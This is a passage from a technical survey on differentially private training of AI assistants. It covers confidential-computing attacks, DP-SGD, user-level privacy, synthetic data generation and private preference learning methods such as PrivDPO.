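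A newer physical attack needs less equipment. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built a small circuit board that someone can install in minutes (*DDRop*, 2026). The board blocks selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The researchers used it to interfere with protected machines on both companies' chips and to forge attestation reports on Intel's.

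Some attacks require only control of the server's software. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) redirects data inside AMD systems so that the security processor fails to set up the protections correctly. *Mior* (2026), another such attack, sends the security processor's data to a device the attacker controls. Both attacks let an operator read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes a different flaw that leaks data left behind in AMD processors.

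Forged reports are especially dangerous for Google's system. If an attacker could make an unapproved program look approved, the key service might give that program the keys to everyone's uploads. Nothing unusual would appear in the public log. Differential privacy wouldn't help, because the attacker would have the original text. Deleting the keys on schedule would limit the damage to uploads whose keys had not yet expired.

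Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that their first version doesn't fully protect against a malicious data-centre operator who can exploit such flaws. They argue that privacy fails only if the hardware is vulnerable and someone running the system exploits the flaw. This assumes that the chip maker and the operator don't work together. The protection is therefore strongest against a curious employee or an undisclosed change to the training program, and weaker against a determined company with physical access to its own servers. Calling the system "provably private" overstates the protection unless the claim includes these conditions.

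Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to find more side channels in TEEs, so they combine TEEs with a new form of secure aggregation. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and the server can decrypt only the noised total, so individual data never appears in readable form, even inside the TEE. Google is introducing this method for statistics on Android's safety features. But the method only calculates sums, and training the new Gboard system requires readable text, so the privacy of that text still depends on the hardware for now.

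## Private fine-tuning and synthetic data for large assistants

Sealed servers can hold a model far too large for a phone, but the noise added for differential privacy is a harder problem. Every parameter that training changes receives noise, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of those parameters. Clipping limits each person's contribution to the same maximum length regardless of model size. With the same settings, a model with a billion parameters therefore gets about 12 times as much noise, relative to one contribution, as a Gboard model with 6.4 million.

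Assistant data are also harder to work with than keyboard data. Millions of phones contribute to a keyboard's single task, whereas a hospital that fine-tunes an assistant to explain treatment plans may have only a few thousand patients. Chats are longer than typed messages, and some people write far more of them than others. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* that protecting each record separately gives users uneven protection when some contribute more records than others. If Marta sends 500 messages and Ben sends one, her overall protection is much weaker than his.

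### Fine-tuning with DP-SGD

The usual method for private training in a data centre is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It resembles the method used for Gboard, but clips the contribution of each training example rather than each phone. At every step, the software picks a random batch of examples, computes a separate gradient for each one and shortens any gradient longer than the clipping limit. It then sums the gradients, adds noise, divides by the batch size and uses the result to update the model.

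Ordinary training needs only the total gradient of a batch, which chips can compute efficiently. DP-SGD needs more computation and memory because it has to clip each example's gradient before adding it to the others. In a model with a billion parameters, the gradient for a single chat takes up two gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Unlike a system that trains on phones, a data centre can choose its batches truly at random, so the developer can count the random sampling towards the privacy guarantee.

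Small adapters such as LoRA reduce both memory use and noise, because training changes only the added matrices. *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2024) uses such methods to make private training simpler and faster. With a five-million-parameter adapter, training adds noise to about as many numbers as in a keyboard model, and one chat's gradient shrinks to ten megabytes.

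According to *DP-SelFT* (2026), private fine-tuning often produces a substantially worse model than ordinary fine-tuning. The paper proposes training only the parameters that matter most for the task. Selecting them using the users' own text would use privacy budget repeatedly, so the method first generates synthetic text under differential privacy and selects them using that text.

### From protecting messages to protecting users

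Suppose every user contributes 16 messages and the developer wants the guarantee to cover whole users at the same epsilon. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to do this.

The first method clips each message's gradient as before and adds more noise. In the worst case, all of Marta's messages land in the same batch and push the model in the same direction, which gives her 16 times the influence of a single message and requires up to 16 times as much noise. Less noise is often enough, because a random batch seldom includes all her messages. Older conversion formulas didn't account for this, and *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) reports that those formulas required orders of magnitude more noise than necessary.

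The second method picks users at random, averages the gradients of each user's messages and clips the average. Marta's messages now count as one contribution, so the noise multiplier can stay as it was. But if the developer can process only 1,024 messages per batch, the batch holds 64 users, and the same noise is divided by 64 instead of 1,024. The noise in the averaged gradient is therefore again 16 times as large.

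What can tip the balance is how much a user's messages differ. If Marta's 16 messages have nothing in common, their gradients largely cancel, and the average is only about a quarter as long as a single gradient. The developer can then lower the clipping limit to a quarter, and the noise falls with it:

| What the guarantee covers | What the software clips | Noise in the averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
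| One message | Each message | 1 |
| One user | Each message | Up to 16 |
| One user with very similar messages | Each user's average | 16 |
| One user with unrelated messages | Each user's average | About 4 |

(The values are relative to the first row. Charles and colleagues support the limit of 16 with calculations and have proved a weaker version of it.)

They tested both methods on a model with 350 million parameters, using posts by 342,477 people on Stack Overflow and articles from 8,759 news sites, treating each site as a user. Clipping by user did at least as well as the other method in every test on Stack Overflow and in many on news, especially with a small epsilon or a lot of computation. Both methods produced a better model than no fine-tuning.

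Contributions to the datasets were also unequal. The average Stack Overflow user had written about 400 posts, but the median was about 128. News sites averaged 81 articles, with a median of about 16. When the researchers clipped each example separately, the best limit on contributions was close to the median. A higher limit would have required more noise for everyone to protect the few heaviest contributors, and a lower one would have discarded too much text.

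With clipping by user, including more people helped more than taking more text from each. Batches of 4,096 users with 64 posts each gave better results than batches of 1,000 users with 256 posts each, for about the same computation. A provider with many users could therefore get better results by using only a few of Marta's chats instead of all of them, and would expose less of her.

These experiments compare methods and don't certify any model as private. The researchers shuffled the data but calculated epsilon as if they had sampled at random. Shuffling can give weaker privacy than random sampling. For the news articles, they also assumed ten times as many sites as there were.

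Clipping by user is also awkward to adopt. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that none of the well-known libraries for private training offered it ready-made, and that developers have to keep track of user identifiers throughout training. A provider that has separated its chats from each other would first have to link each user's chats again.

### The price of training from scratch

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how privacy changes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise and used the results to predict how other combinations would perform.

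For a given amount of computation, the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. With 10^22 arithmetic operations, it has about 100 million parameters instead of about 10 billion. The remaining computation goes into much larger batches, which dilute the noise. For epsilons between 1 and 10, a good private model trains on 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual guideline of 20 for ordinary training.

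Extra computation eventually stops improving a privately trained model unless the developer also gets data from more people or accepts a weaker privacy guarantee (a higher epsilon). With data from 100 million people and an epsilon of 1, the gains stop at about 10^20 operations, when the best model has 114 million parameters. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well would take 10^23 operations, an epsilon of about 10 and data from about a billion people, which is more users than most assistants have.

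Google used this research to train VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, on the web pages, code and scientific articles it had used for an earlier Gemma model. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 text sequences in each batch. That comes to roughly 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter. The model could learn despite the added noise because the batches were so large. With a noise multiplier of 0.61, the total noise in each averaged gradient was about 4% of the maximum gradient length that clipping allows. With batches of 1,000, the same noise would have been 19 times that maximum.

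VaultGemma's epsilon is 2, but the privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for someone whose writing fills many sequences.

Google compared the model with Gemma 3 1B, a newer model trained without differential privacy, and with a version of GPT-2:

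| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates how much performance is lost to privacy, because VaultGemma also used an older design and training recipe. Google found no memorization in VaultGemma. When given 50 tokens from each of about a million training texts, the model never produced the next 50, even approximately. All the Gemma models trained without differential privacy reproduced training text at a measurable rate.

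VaultGemma still appears to be the largest open model trained from scratch this way. Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page lists new work up to October 2026 but no successor. Google's more recent advice is about fine-tuning. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) describes how companies can adapt Gemma models to their own data with the software library used for VaultGemma.

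Fine-tuning is also the more relevant case for users' chats. The model already knows the language and has much less to learn from the chats, so it may not need data from a billion people. McKenna and colleagues leave open how their laws change for fine-tuning. But a private fine-tuning run protects only the chats used in that run. If the original model had already memorized Marta's letter, the added noise would not remove it.

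### Synthetic text from a public model

Instead of training a large model on private text, a developer can train it on similar text written by another model. Engineers can read this synthetic text, correct it and use it to train as many models as they like.

The simplest version uses no user data. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), Google researchers used a large language model to improve the text for the first phase of training a Gboard model, before it learns from data on users' phones. The language model selected web pages on topics that people might discuss on their phones, turned some of those pages into chats, and invented other chats from scratch. The prompt for the invented chats specified the writer's age and gender, the app, the time and day, the recipient and the topic.

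The researchers trained a keyboard model on each collection and tested it on what people in two countries had typed:

| Training text | Next word correct, United States | Next word correct, India |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 11.82% | 4.41% |
| Web text selected by the language model | 14.25% | 4.91% |
| Synthetic chats only | 13.08% | 4.01% |
| Selected web text and synthetic chats | 14.52% | 5.25% |

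The combination did better than web text by 22.8% in the United States and 19.0% in India, both in relative terms. Selecting suitable web pages achieved most of the American gain by itself. In India, the synthetic chats alone did worse than ordinary web text. The prompts didn't mention a country, and the researchers suspect that the chats resembled Indian users' typing less closely than American users'.

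Private training on real typing then raised the American model's accuracy to more than 17%. The model that started on the new text reached 17% after about 600 rounds, while one that started on ordinary web text took 1,100. Fewer rounds also mean a stronger privacy guarantee. In live use, Americans changed 0.64% fewer words with the new model than with one that had the same guarantee but had started on web text. In India, the difference was only 0.05%. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) still calls private training on users' data critical for launching these small models.

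A small private model can also improve the training text for a larger one. Wu and colleagues kept only texts to which the keyboard model assigned at least as high a probability after training on real typing as before. Only 19% of the collection remained, but a new model trained on that portion was more accurate in the United States (15.09%) than one trained on the full collection. The selection did not weaken the privacy guarantee, because differential privacy covers anything a developer does with a private model's output without going back to the users' data.

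Google uses a similar method for Gboard's proofreading feature, which needs a model too large to train on phones. Gemini, Google's large model, adds common typing and grammar errors to synthetic sentences to make pairs of wrong and corrected text. Small models trained privately on users' typing then score these pairs. Another model uses the scores to estimate which pairs will help in real use, and Google gives those more weight when training the proofreading model. Xu and Zhang report that this helps but don't say by how much.

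### A generator trained on private text

The second approach fine-tunes the writing model itself on users' text with DP-SGD. The model then writes new examples, and the developer can train other models on them as usual. The 2024 survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* describes an early test by Yue and colleagues, who fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on public restaurant and business reviews. The largest versions wrote the most realistic reviews. Without differential privacy, the generator reproduced planted canaries 80% of the time, while private training effectively protected them.

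The same approach can produce instructions for an assistant. Wu and colleagues cite *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Yu, Kairouz and others, as one method that uses private data this way. For example, a generator trained on thousands of requests like Marta's might write, "Ask my landlord for more time to pay, but don't mention that I lost my job." A second model or a paid writer could then supply a good answer. This would help keep the finished assistant from revealing Marta's request, and it would also keep her request from human reviewers, since the people who write and rate answers would see only the synthetic ones.

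This approach requires users' text to be on a server, whether or not the server is sealed, because a phone lacks the capacity to train the generator.

### Candidate texts and noisy votes

The third approach leaves the text on users' devices and asks only which synthetic texts resemble it. Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *PrE-Text*, describe the following loop:

1. The server gathers candidate texts that contain no private data, for instance from the web or a public model.
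2. It converts each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the text's topic and style, and sends the embeddings to the phones.
3. Each phone computes embeddings of its owner's texts. Every text gives one vote to the nearest candidate.
4. The phone adds a little noise to the count for every candidate, including those with no votes. Secure aggregation then gives the server only the noisy totals.
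5. The server subtracts a fixed threshold from each total and drops candidates with nothing left. It draws the next set of candidates at random in proportion to the remaining votes, so a popular text can appear several times.
6. A language model varies the survivors by replacing some of their words, and the phones vote again.

One round might look like this, with a threshold of 20:

| Candidate | Votes | With noise | After the threshold | Share of the next set |
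|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Could I swap to the late shift?" | 300 | 289 | 269 | 91% |
| "Are you free for tennis on Sunday?" | 40 | 46 | 26 | 9% |
| "The flour delivery never came." | 8 | 13 | 0 | 0% |

After the last round, the server prompts a larger public model with survivors from all rounds, three at a time, to generate more texts like them. This step uses no private data, so the server can generate as much text as it needs.

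A small model that would fit on a phone was trained on the synthetic text. At epsilons of 1.29 and 7.58, it predicted the next word about as well as models trained on the devices themselves, or better. Compared with on-device training, the phones exchanged about 100 times less data per round, did about a sixth of the computation and took part in a ninth as many rounds. Training on the synthetic text also improved a model too large for phones.

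However, the 1,250 phones were simulated. Three of the four private datasets came from a public collection of web text, which the researchers divided among the phones at random. The first candidates came from another part of that collection, so they probably resembled the private texts more closely than they would have resembled real messages. Random division also made the simulated users much more alike than real people are.

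In 2025, Apple announced a similar method for email summaries in Apple Intelligence. Apple writes a large number of synthetic emails on various topics and sends their embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners share analytics data. Each device compares them with a few recent emails and reports the closest match, with noise that hides its choice. Apple learns only which synthetic emails the devices chose most often. If devices often choose an invitation to play tennis, Apple can write versions about football or other sports for the next round. It can use the final collection to test or train its models.

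Apple hasn't published an epsilon for this method, so outsiders can't tell how strong the protection is. But each device sends much less information than a model update contains, and the emails stay on the device.

### What synthetic text leaves out

Rare topics disappear first. In the example, eight texts about a missing flour delivery matched a candidate, but the threshold removed that candidate. The threshold has to remove candidates with only a few votes because they are hard to distinguish from noise and might reveal something about a particular person. Public models also tend to use common language when they write freely. The chats that Google's model wrote from scratch used only 79.3% of the keyboard's vocabulary, compared with 99.6% for web text. Basing the chats on web pages raised their share to 99.0%.

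Real mistakes are also hard to invent. A model can add spelling errors from a list, but few engineers would have thought to include "lov" and "kno", cut-off words Apple found in users' typing. An assistant's own mistakes matter even more. Marta's correction was useful because the assistant had named her illness when it shouldn't have, and a model writing both sides of a conversation may not produce that mistake.

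Voting probably works worst for longer conversations, because it selects texts by their overall similarity, which captures little of how a user reacts to a poor answer, gives up or changes her mind. Wu and colleagues generated chats with several turns, but used them only to train a keyboard model, which they judged by its next-word accuracy and its effect on people's typing. Neither they nor Hou and colleagues tested whether synthetic conversations can replace users' corrections of an assistant.

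Synthetic text isn't automatically private either. It carries a formal guarantee only if no user data went into it or if every step that used such data was differentially private. Pasting a real chat into the prompt as an example breaks this condition, and so does selecting the best synthetic chats by comparing them with real ones without adding noise. The condition also applies to the generator's training. If a provider trains its assistant on users' chats without differential privacy and then uses it to write synthetic ones, Marta's letter could reappear in them.

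### Use in current assistants

As of December 2026, no developer of a leading assistant is publicly known to train it on consumers' chats with a formal differential privacy guarantee. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) reports that many AI companies say they train on chats. The protections these companies describe are mostly filtering, removing account details and limiting access. A company could be using differential privacy without announcing it, but users would have no epsilon or privacy unit to check.

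The known uses come close to training a large assistant privately on user interactions, but none does so. Google trains its keyboard models privately and uses them to choose text for a larger proofreading model. It has also published a privacy-preserving method for studying how people use chatbots, but the method produces insights for developers rather than a trained assistant. Apple says it doesn't use private personal data or user interactions to train its foundation models, the large general models behind its AI features. Votes from its devices can still influence which synthetic emails it uses for training, so the topics users write about affect the models, while their sentences stay on their phones.

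## Learning from ratings and preferences under privacy

Synthetic chats can imitate users' requests, but developers also need to know which answers people prefer. A rating contains much less data than a conversation, so it is easier to protect. Several recent methods protect ratings with little loss in model performance, but the most successful of them treat the rest of the conversation as public.

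### How a choice changes the model

In the older method, the assistant learns to earn high scores from a reward model. Developers usually assume that the difference between two answers' scores determines how likely people are to prefer one to the other:

Pr[A preferred to B] = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If Marta's second draft scores 3 and her first scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the second 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the predicted probability of the choices people actually made.

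Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scores and adjusts the assistant itself to reduce this loss:

loss = −ln σ( β × ln[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β × ln[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the other. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the frozen copy gives it. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how close the model stays to the copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. With β at 0.1, if training doubles the probability of Marta's second draft and halves that of her first, the loss falls to 0.626.

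A choice can reveal someone's religion, health or investment strategy as well as their political views. Someone who prefers a meal plan with no meals during daylight is probably fasting for Ramadan, and someone who picks an exercise plan for people with weak legs may have an illness. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of investment advisers who disclose their strategies and appetite for risk by rating a model's recommendations.

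Models also memorize people's choices between answers. Jiang and colleagues had an attacker guess which of two answers a person had preferred, then subtracted how well the attacker could guess using the original model and general patterns in people's preferences. After ordinary DPO, the attacker still had an advantage of 7 to 10 percentage points on pairs from the training data.

### Which part of the record is private

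A developer has to decide which part of a record to protect. Protecting only the stated preference makes sense if everything else in the record is public. In one OpenAI dataset, for example, annotators compared two model-written summaries of a public Reddit post. An outsider could already know the post and both summaries, so only the annotator's preference was secret.

In real chats, the message itself can be sensitive. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) describes a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who has early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks about changing medication. The message contains no name, but the details together could identify the writer. If a privacy guarantee covered only the engineer's choice between answers, the diagnosis would be unprotected.

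The text of a chat can also reveal which answer the user preferred. Marta's app could randomize her thumbs-up before sending it, but the server would still have her complaint about the first draft and perhaps her thanks for the second. For real chats, the privacy guarantee should therefore cover the prompt, the answers and the choice together.

As with messages, the protection should also cover everything from one user. Protecting only the choice is still useful for paid annotators who work with public prompts and users who agree to compare answers to such prompts.

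### Randomized response

Randomized response, the coin-flipping method from the drug survey, is the simplest way to protect a choice. The person's device reports the true choice with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and the opposite one otherwise. At ε = 1, it reports the true choice 73% of the time.

Training on the flipped choices as if they were true makes the model underestimate how strong people's preferences are. If 80% of people prefer one answer, only about 64% of the reports will show that preference. The developer knows how often devices flip choices, so it can correct for this on average, but this doesn't restore the lost information.

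Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, express the loss as a smaller effective number of ratings:

effective number = actual number × [(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)]²

With 1,000 ratings and an epsilon of 1, about 731 reports are true and 269 are false. The false reports cancel an equal number of true ones, leaving 46% of the original signal. If opinions are fairly evenly divided, the random variation in the reports stays about the same. The value of the data is then proportional to the square of the signal, so these reports are about 21% as useful as 1,000 true ones (0.46 squared is about 0.21).

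| Epsilon per rating | True choice reported | Clear ratings that 1,000 reports are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 60 |
| 1 | 73% | 214 |
| 2 | 88% | 580 |
| 3 | 95% | 819 |

This method works badly for people who give many ratings. Suppose Marta rates ten answers and the developer promises her a total epsilon of 1. Split evenly, that gives each rating an epsilon of 0.1, and all ten together are worth about 0.025 of one clear rating. At that rate, the developer would need about 40,000 people with ten ratings each to learn as much as from 1,000 clear ratings. If the developer instead used only one of Marta's ratings, with the full epsilon of 1, it would be worth 0.214 of a clear rating, more than eight times as much as all ten.

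### PrivDPO

PrivDPO, which Jiang and colleagues published in August 2026, builds the randomness into DPO training. It relies on a simple property of the DPO gradient, which for one pair of answers is:

gradient = −β × s × v

The direction v depends only on the prompt and the two answers. The number s lies between 0 and 1 and increases as the model leans more towards the rejected answer. If Marta had chosen the other answer, v would be the same and s would become s − 1. Her choice therefore affects only one number, even if the model has billions of parameters, so the developer has to randomize only that number.

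PrivDPO replaces s with one of two values:

s + 1 / (e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

s − 1 − 1 / (e^ε − 1), otherwise

With an epsilon of 1 and an s of 0.5, its value at the start of training, the replacement is 1.08 with a probability of 73% and −1.08 with a probability of 27%. The average is still 0.5, so across many ratings the model moves in the right direction. If Marta had made the opposite choice, the two probabilities would have been swapped. Seeing the replacement can therefore change an observer's odds about her choice by a factor of at most 2.7.

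The software multiplies each pair's loss by a random weight, which is sometimes negative. It doesn't have to compute or clip a separate gradient for each pair, so training takes hardly any longer than ordinary DPO.

Jiang and colleagues tested PrivDPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of 161,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic collected to make models helpful and harmless. The table shows how often the trained model, relative to the frozen copy, favoured the answer that people had preferred in unseen pairs. Guessing would score 50%.

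| Model | Epsilon 0.5 | Epsilon 1 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 56.9% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 59.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 61.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 63.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 65.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 65.2% | not reported | not reported |

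At an epsilon of 1, the three smaller models lost only 1 to 3 points. The 3-billion Qwen model's results kept improving as epsilon rose to 2. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 compare answers from private models trained at an epsilon of 0.5 with answers from models trained by ordinary DPO. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4.1 chose the private models' answers 40% to 49% of the time, a visible but moderate loss in quality. The attacker's advantage in guessing training choices fell from almost 10 points to nearly zero.

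The size of the dataset helps explain these results. By the formula for randomized response, 161,000 ratings at an epsilon of 0.5 are as informative as nearly 10,000 ratings without noise. The formula also applies to PrivDPO, which is mathematically very close to randomized response. Zhang and colleagues include a version of randomized response with a corrected loss, whose gradient differs from PrivDPO's only by a constant factor. Jiang and colleagues compared their method with randomized response without this correction, which reached only 58.6% on the 3-billion Qwen model at an epsilon of 0.5, so their comparison shows the benefit of the correction more than the benefit of a new kind of noise. The more important result is that the corrected method works on a model with 32 billion parameters.

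They also tried DP-SGD, which adds noise to every parameter, on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Even at an epsilon of 16, the model scored only 55%, and training took six times as long as ordinary DPO. But DP-SGD protects the prompt and answers as well as the choice, which is harder than protecting the choice alone. They also used batches of only 64 pairs, far too few to dilute the noise well.

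PrivDPO is limited for real chats because it protects one rating at a time. A user who rates 20 answers at an epsilon of 0.5 each has a total epsilon of 10, and each additional pass over the data adds the full epsilon again. The proof also depends on the exact DPO loss, so it doesn't apply to variants of that loss.

The biggest limit is the assumption that prompts and answers are public. Developers usually fine-tune the model on the preferred answers before DPO, which would reveal the choices. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning equally on both answers, without adding noise. This is harmless when the text is public, but in Marta's case it would train the model directly on the draft that names her illness.

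### Protecting all of one user's choices

Zhang and colleagues show that with randomized response and a fixed privacy budget per user, the error grows as each person contributes more ratings. They designed AUP-RLHF so that additional ratings reduce the error instead. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that uses a reward model.

At every step, the software averages the gradients from each user's ratings, as in clipping by user. It then runs a noisy check of whether most of these averages are close together, and stops if they aren't. Otherwise it leaves out users who are far from the rest, averages the others and adds noise in proportion to the distance it allows between users. An average over more ratings varies less, so when users have many ratings, the software can allow a smaller distance and add less noise. But people with unusual preferences are the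 most likely to be left out.

AUP-RLHF reduced the noise substantially compared with ordinary clipping by user at larger epsilons. With 50 ratings per user and an epsilon of 8, the effective noise was 0.19 instead of 0.75. At an epsilon of 1, the advantage disappeared, with values of 2.43 and 2.40. When the total number of ratings was fixed, having fewer users with more ratings each still meant more noise.

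The researchers tested the method on Reddit summaries with 1,800 users, assigning 50 ratings to each. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those from a model that had received no preference training. At an epsilon of 3, every private method lost more than half of the comparisons, so the preference training had made the summaries worse. At an epsilon of 8, AUP-RLHF won 63% on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, up from 39% at an epsilon of 3. Protecting all of a user's choices is therefore much harder than protecting each separately, at least with so few users.

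### Adding noise only to the reward model

Cho and Sun protect the whole record, including the prompt and answers, without adding noise to the assistant. They freeze a language model and use its internal representation of each answer as a feature vector. They then use DP-SGD to train a small reward model that assigns a weight to each feature. Very few parameters receive noise, and the developer can limit the vector's norm in advance, so clipping rarely distorts the gradients.

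The assistant never trains on the users' records. It writes several answers to each new question and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Scoring answers with the private reward model uses no more of the privacy budget, but writing several answers per question takes more computing time. Quality is also limited, because the reward model can only choose among answers that the assistant would write anyway.

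In one example of this limit, a user asked for a company founder's phone number, and raters preferred a refusal. The reward model selected an invented number when it had only two or four candidate answers to choose from, and a refusal when it had eight or more.

Cho and Sun also analyse how far the resulting assistant falls short of the best possible one. The error from limited data is inversely proportional to the number of records, while the additional error from privacy is inversely proportional to the square of that number. Doubling the data halves the first error and quarters the second, so with enough data, privacy adds almost no error. They prove that, except with very small datasets, no private method can achieve a much better rate under their assumptions, one of which is that people's preferences depend on a simple weighted sum of the features.

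With randomized response, by contrast, the share of information lost doesn't shrink as ratings are added. At an epsilon of 1, it is always 79%. As with Apple's emoji counts, the loss is greater because the data is hidden even from the developer. Cho and Sun's method loses less but needs the raw records. Assistant providers usually have the chats on their servers already, so it makes more sense for most of them.

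The experiment used 32,000 training pairs from HH-RLHF and an older two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table shows how often each method favoured the preferred answer on 8,000 unseen pairs:

| Method | Epsilon 0.5 | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| DPO with DP-SGD | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Noise in both the reward model and the assistant | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

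The private reward model clearly learned something, while the other two methods did little better than guessing. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers measured the other two by the total probability they gave each answer, without comparing that probability with the original model's, as DPO does. A larger epsilon improved the private reward model very little, and Cho and Sun suspect that the frozen features, not the noise, now limit its accuracy. Apart from examples such as the phone number, they did not test whether the assistant's final answers improved.

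A private reward model can also produce training data. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, group private records with similar preferences and train a small reward model for each group, with differential privacy at every step. A language model then writes several answers to each public prompt. The software picks a group at random, favoring larger groups, and uses that group's reward model to select the best and worst answers. The resulting pairs contain no user text, and developers can use them with DPO or any similar method.

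At an epsilon of 2, a Pythia model trained on these pairs won 56.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o on HH-RLHF, while one trained on the real data won 37.0%. The newly written answers were probably better training material than the old ones in the dataset, since adding noise can't explain the improvement.

| Method | What it protects | Whose contribution it covers |
|---|---|---|
| PrivDPO | The choice | One rating |
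| AUP-RLHF | The choice | All of one user's ratings |
| Cho and Sun | Prompt, answers and choice | One record |
| Gao and Yang | Prompt, answers and choice | One record |

None of the four papers claims to protect all of a user's prompts, answers and choices together, which real chats need. AUP-RLHF may come closest, because it adds noise to gradients instead of flipping choices, and the same procedure could in principle cover prompts too. One could also train Cho and Sun's small reward model with clipping by user. Because that model has so few parameters, it would probably lose less accuracy than a whole assistant trained privately.

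### Learning while people use the assistant

The methods above learn from a fixed collection of ratings, but a live assistant such as Cursor's can learn continuously, and each new version changes what users see and rate next. Wu and colleagues describe their theory of private learning as the first for this situation.

In one method, the assistant shows the user two answers to each prompt. One comes from its current best strategy, and the other is an exploratory answer whose quality is still uncertain. The user picks one, and their device applies randomized response to the choice before sending it to the developer, who uses it to update the reward estimates.

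Wu and colleagues prove that the total shortfall compared with the best possible assistant grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million would roughly double it. Privacy multiplies this bound by 1 / (e^ε − 1)², which makes it about 270 times larger at an epsilon of 0.1 than at 1. The guarantee covers each choice separately, so someone who uses the assistant every day would soon need an epsilon that small. They tested only the version of their method that learns from a fixed collection of data.

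### How far the tests are from real feedback

None of these experiments used ratings from people who were using an assistant for their own purposes. Paid annotators supplied most of the human choices in HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries, while an AI model produced the ratings in UltraFeedback, another dataset used to test PrivDPO. Unlike an annotator, who compares answers as a job, Marta rates an answer only if she feels like it. She may also approve of a note because it worked on her manager, which nobody else can tell from the text.

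The users in the AUP-RLHF tests were also artificial, with exactly ten or 50 ratings each, whereas real users contribute very unequal amounts.

Live feedback also often lacks the pairs DPO needs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Marta's two drafts happen to make a pair, but most ratings, such as a thumbs-up, apply to a single answer. KTO, a variant of DPO, can learn from single ratings, but PrivDPO's guarantee doesn't extend to it. Corrections such as "leave out my diagnosis" contain more information than either kind of rating, and randomized response can't protect them because a sentence has no opposite to report in its place.

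## What privacy protection costs in personalization and aligned behaviour

How much differential privacy hurts a shared model depends largely on how many users share the habits or preferences being learned. A strong user-level guarantee keeps the model from learning that one user, Marta, likes her notes without a greeting or that she calls her sourdough starter "the old lady". The model can still learn what thousands of users want, such as leaving a diagnosis out of a note to a manager.

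### How large a group must be

A rough calculation gives the size of the smallest group that a private model can learn from. Suppose that N people each contribute once, in rounds of m people, so training takes N/m rounds. In each round, the server adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of z × C (the noise multiplier times the clipping limit). For a group of g people:

largest possible signal = g × C

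noise after all rounds = z × C × √(N/m)

The noise grows only with the square root of the number of rounds because independent draws partly cancel. Signal and noise are equally large when:

g = z × √(N/m)

With Google's settings for British English (6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier z of 7), the group would need about 275 people among 10 million users, or 19 among 50,000. The privacy guarantee would be strong, since a single contribution gives a rho of 1/(2z²), or about 0.01, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 1 at a delta of 10^-10.

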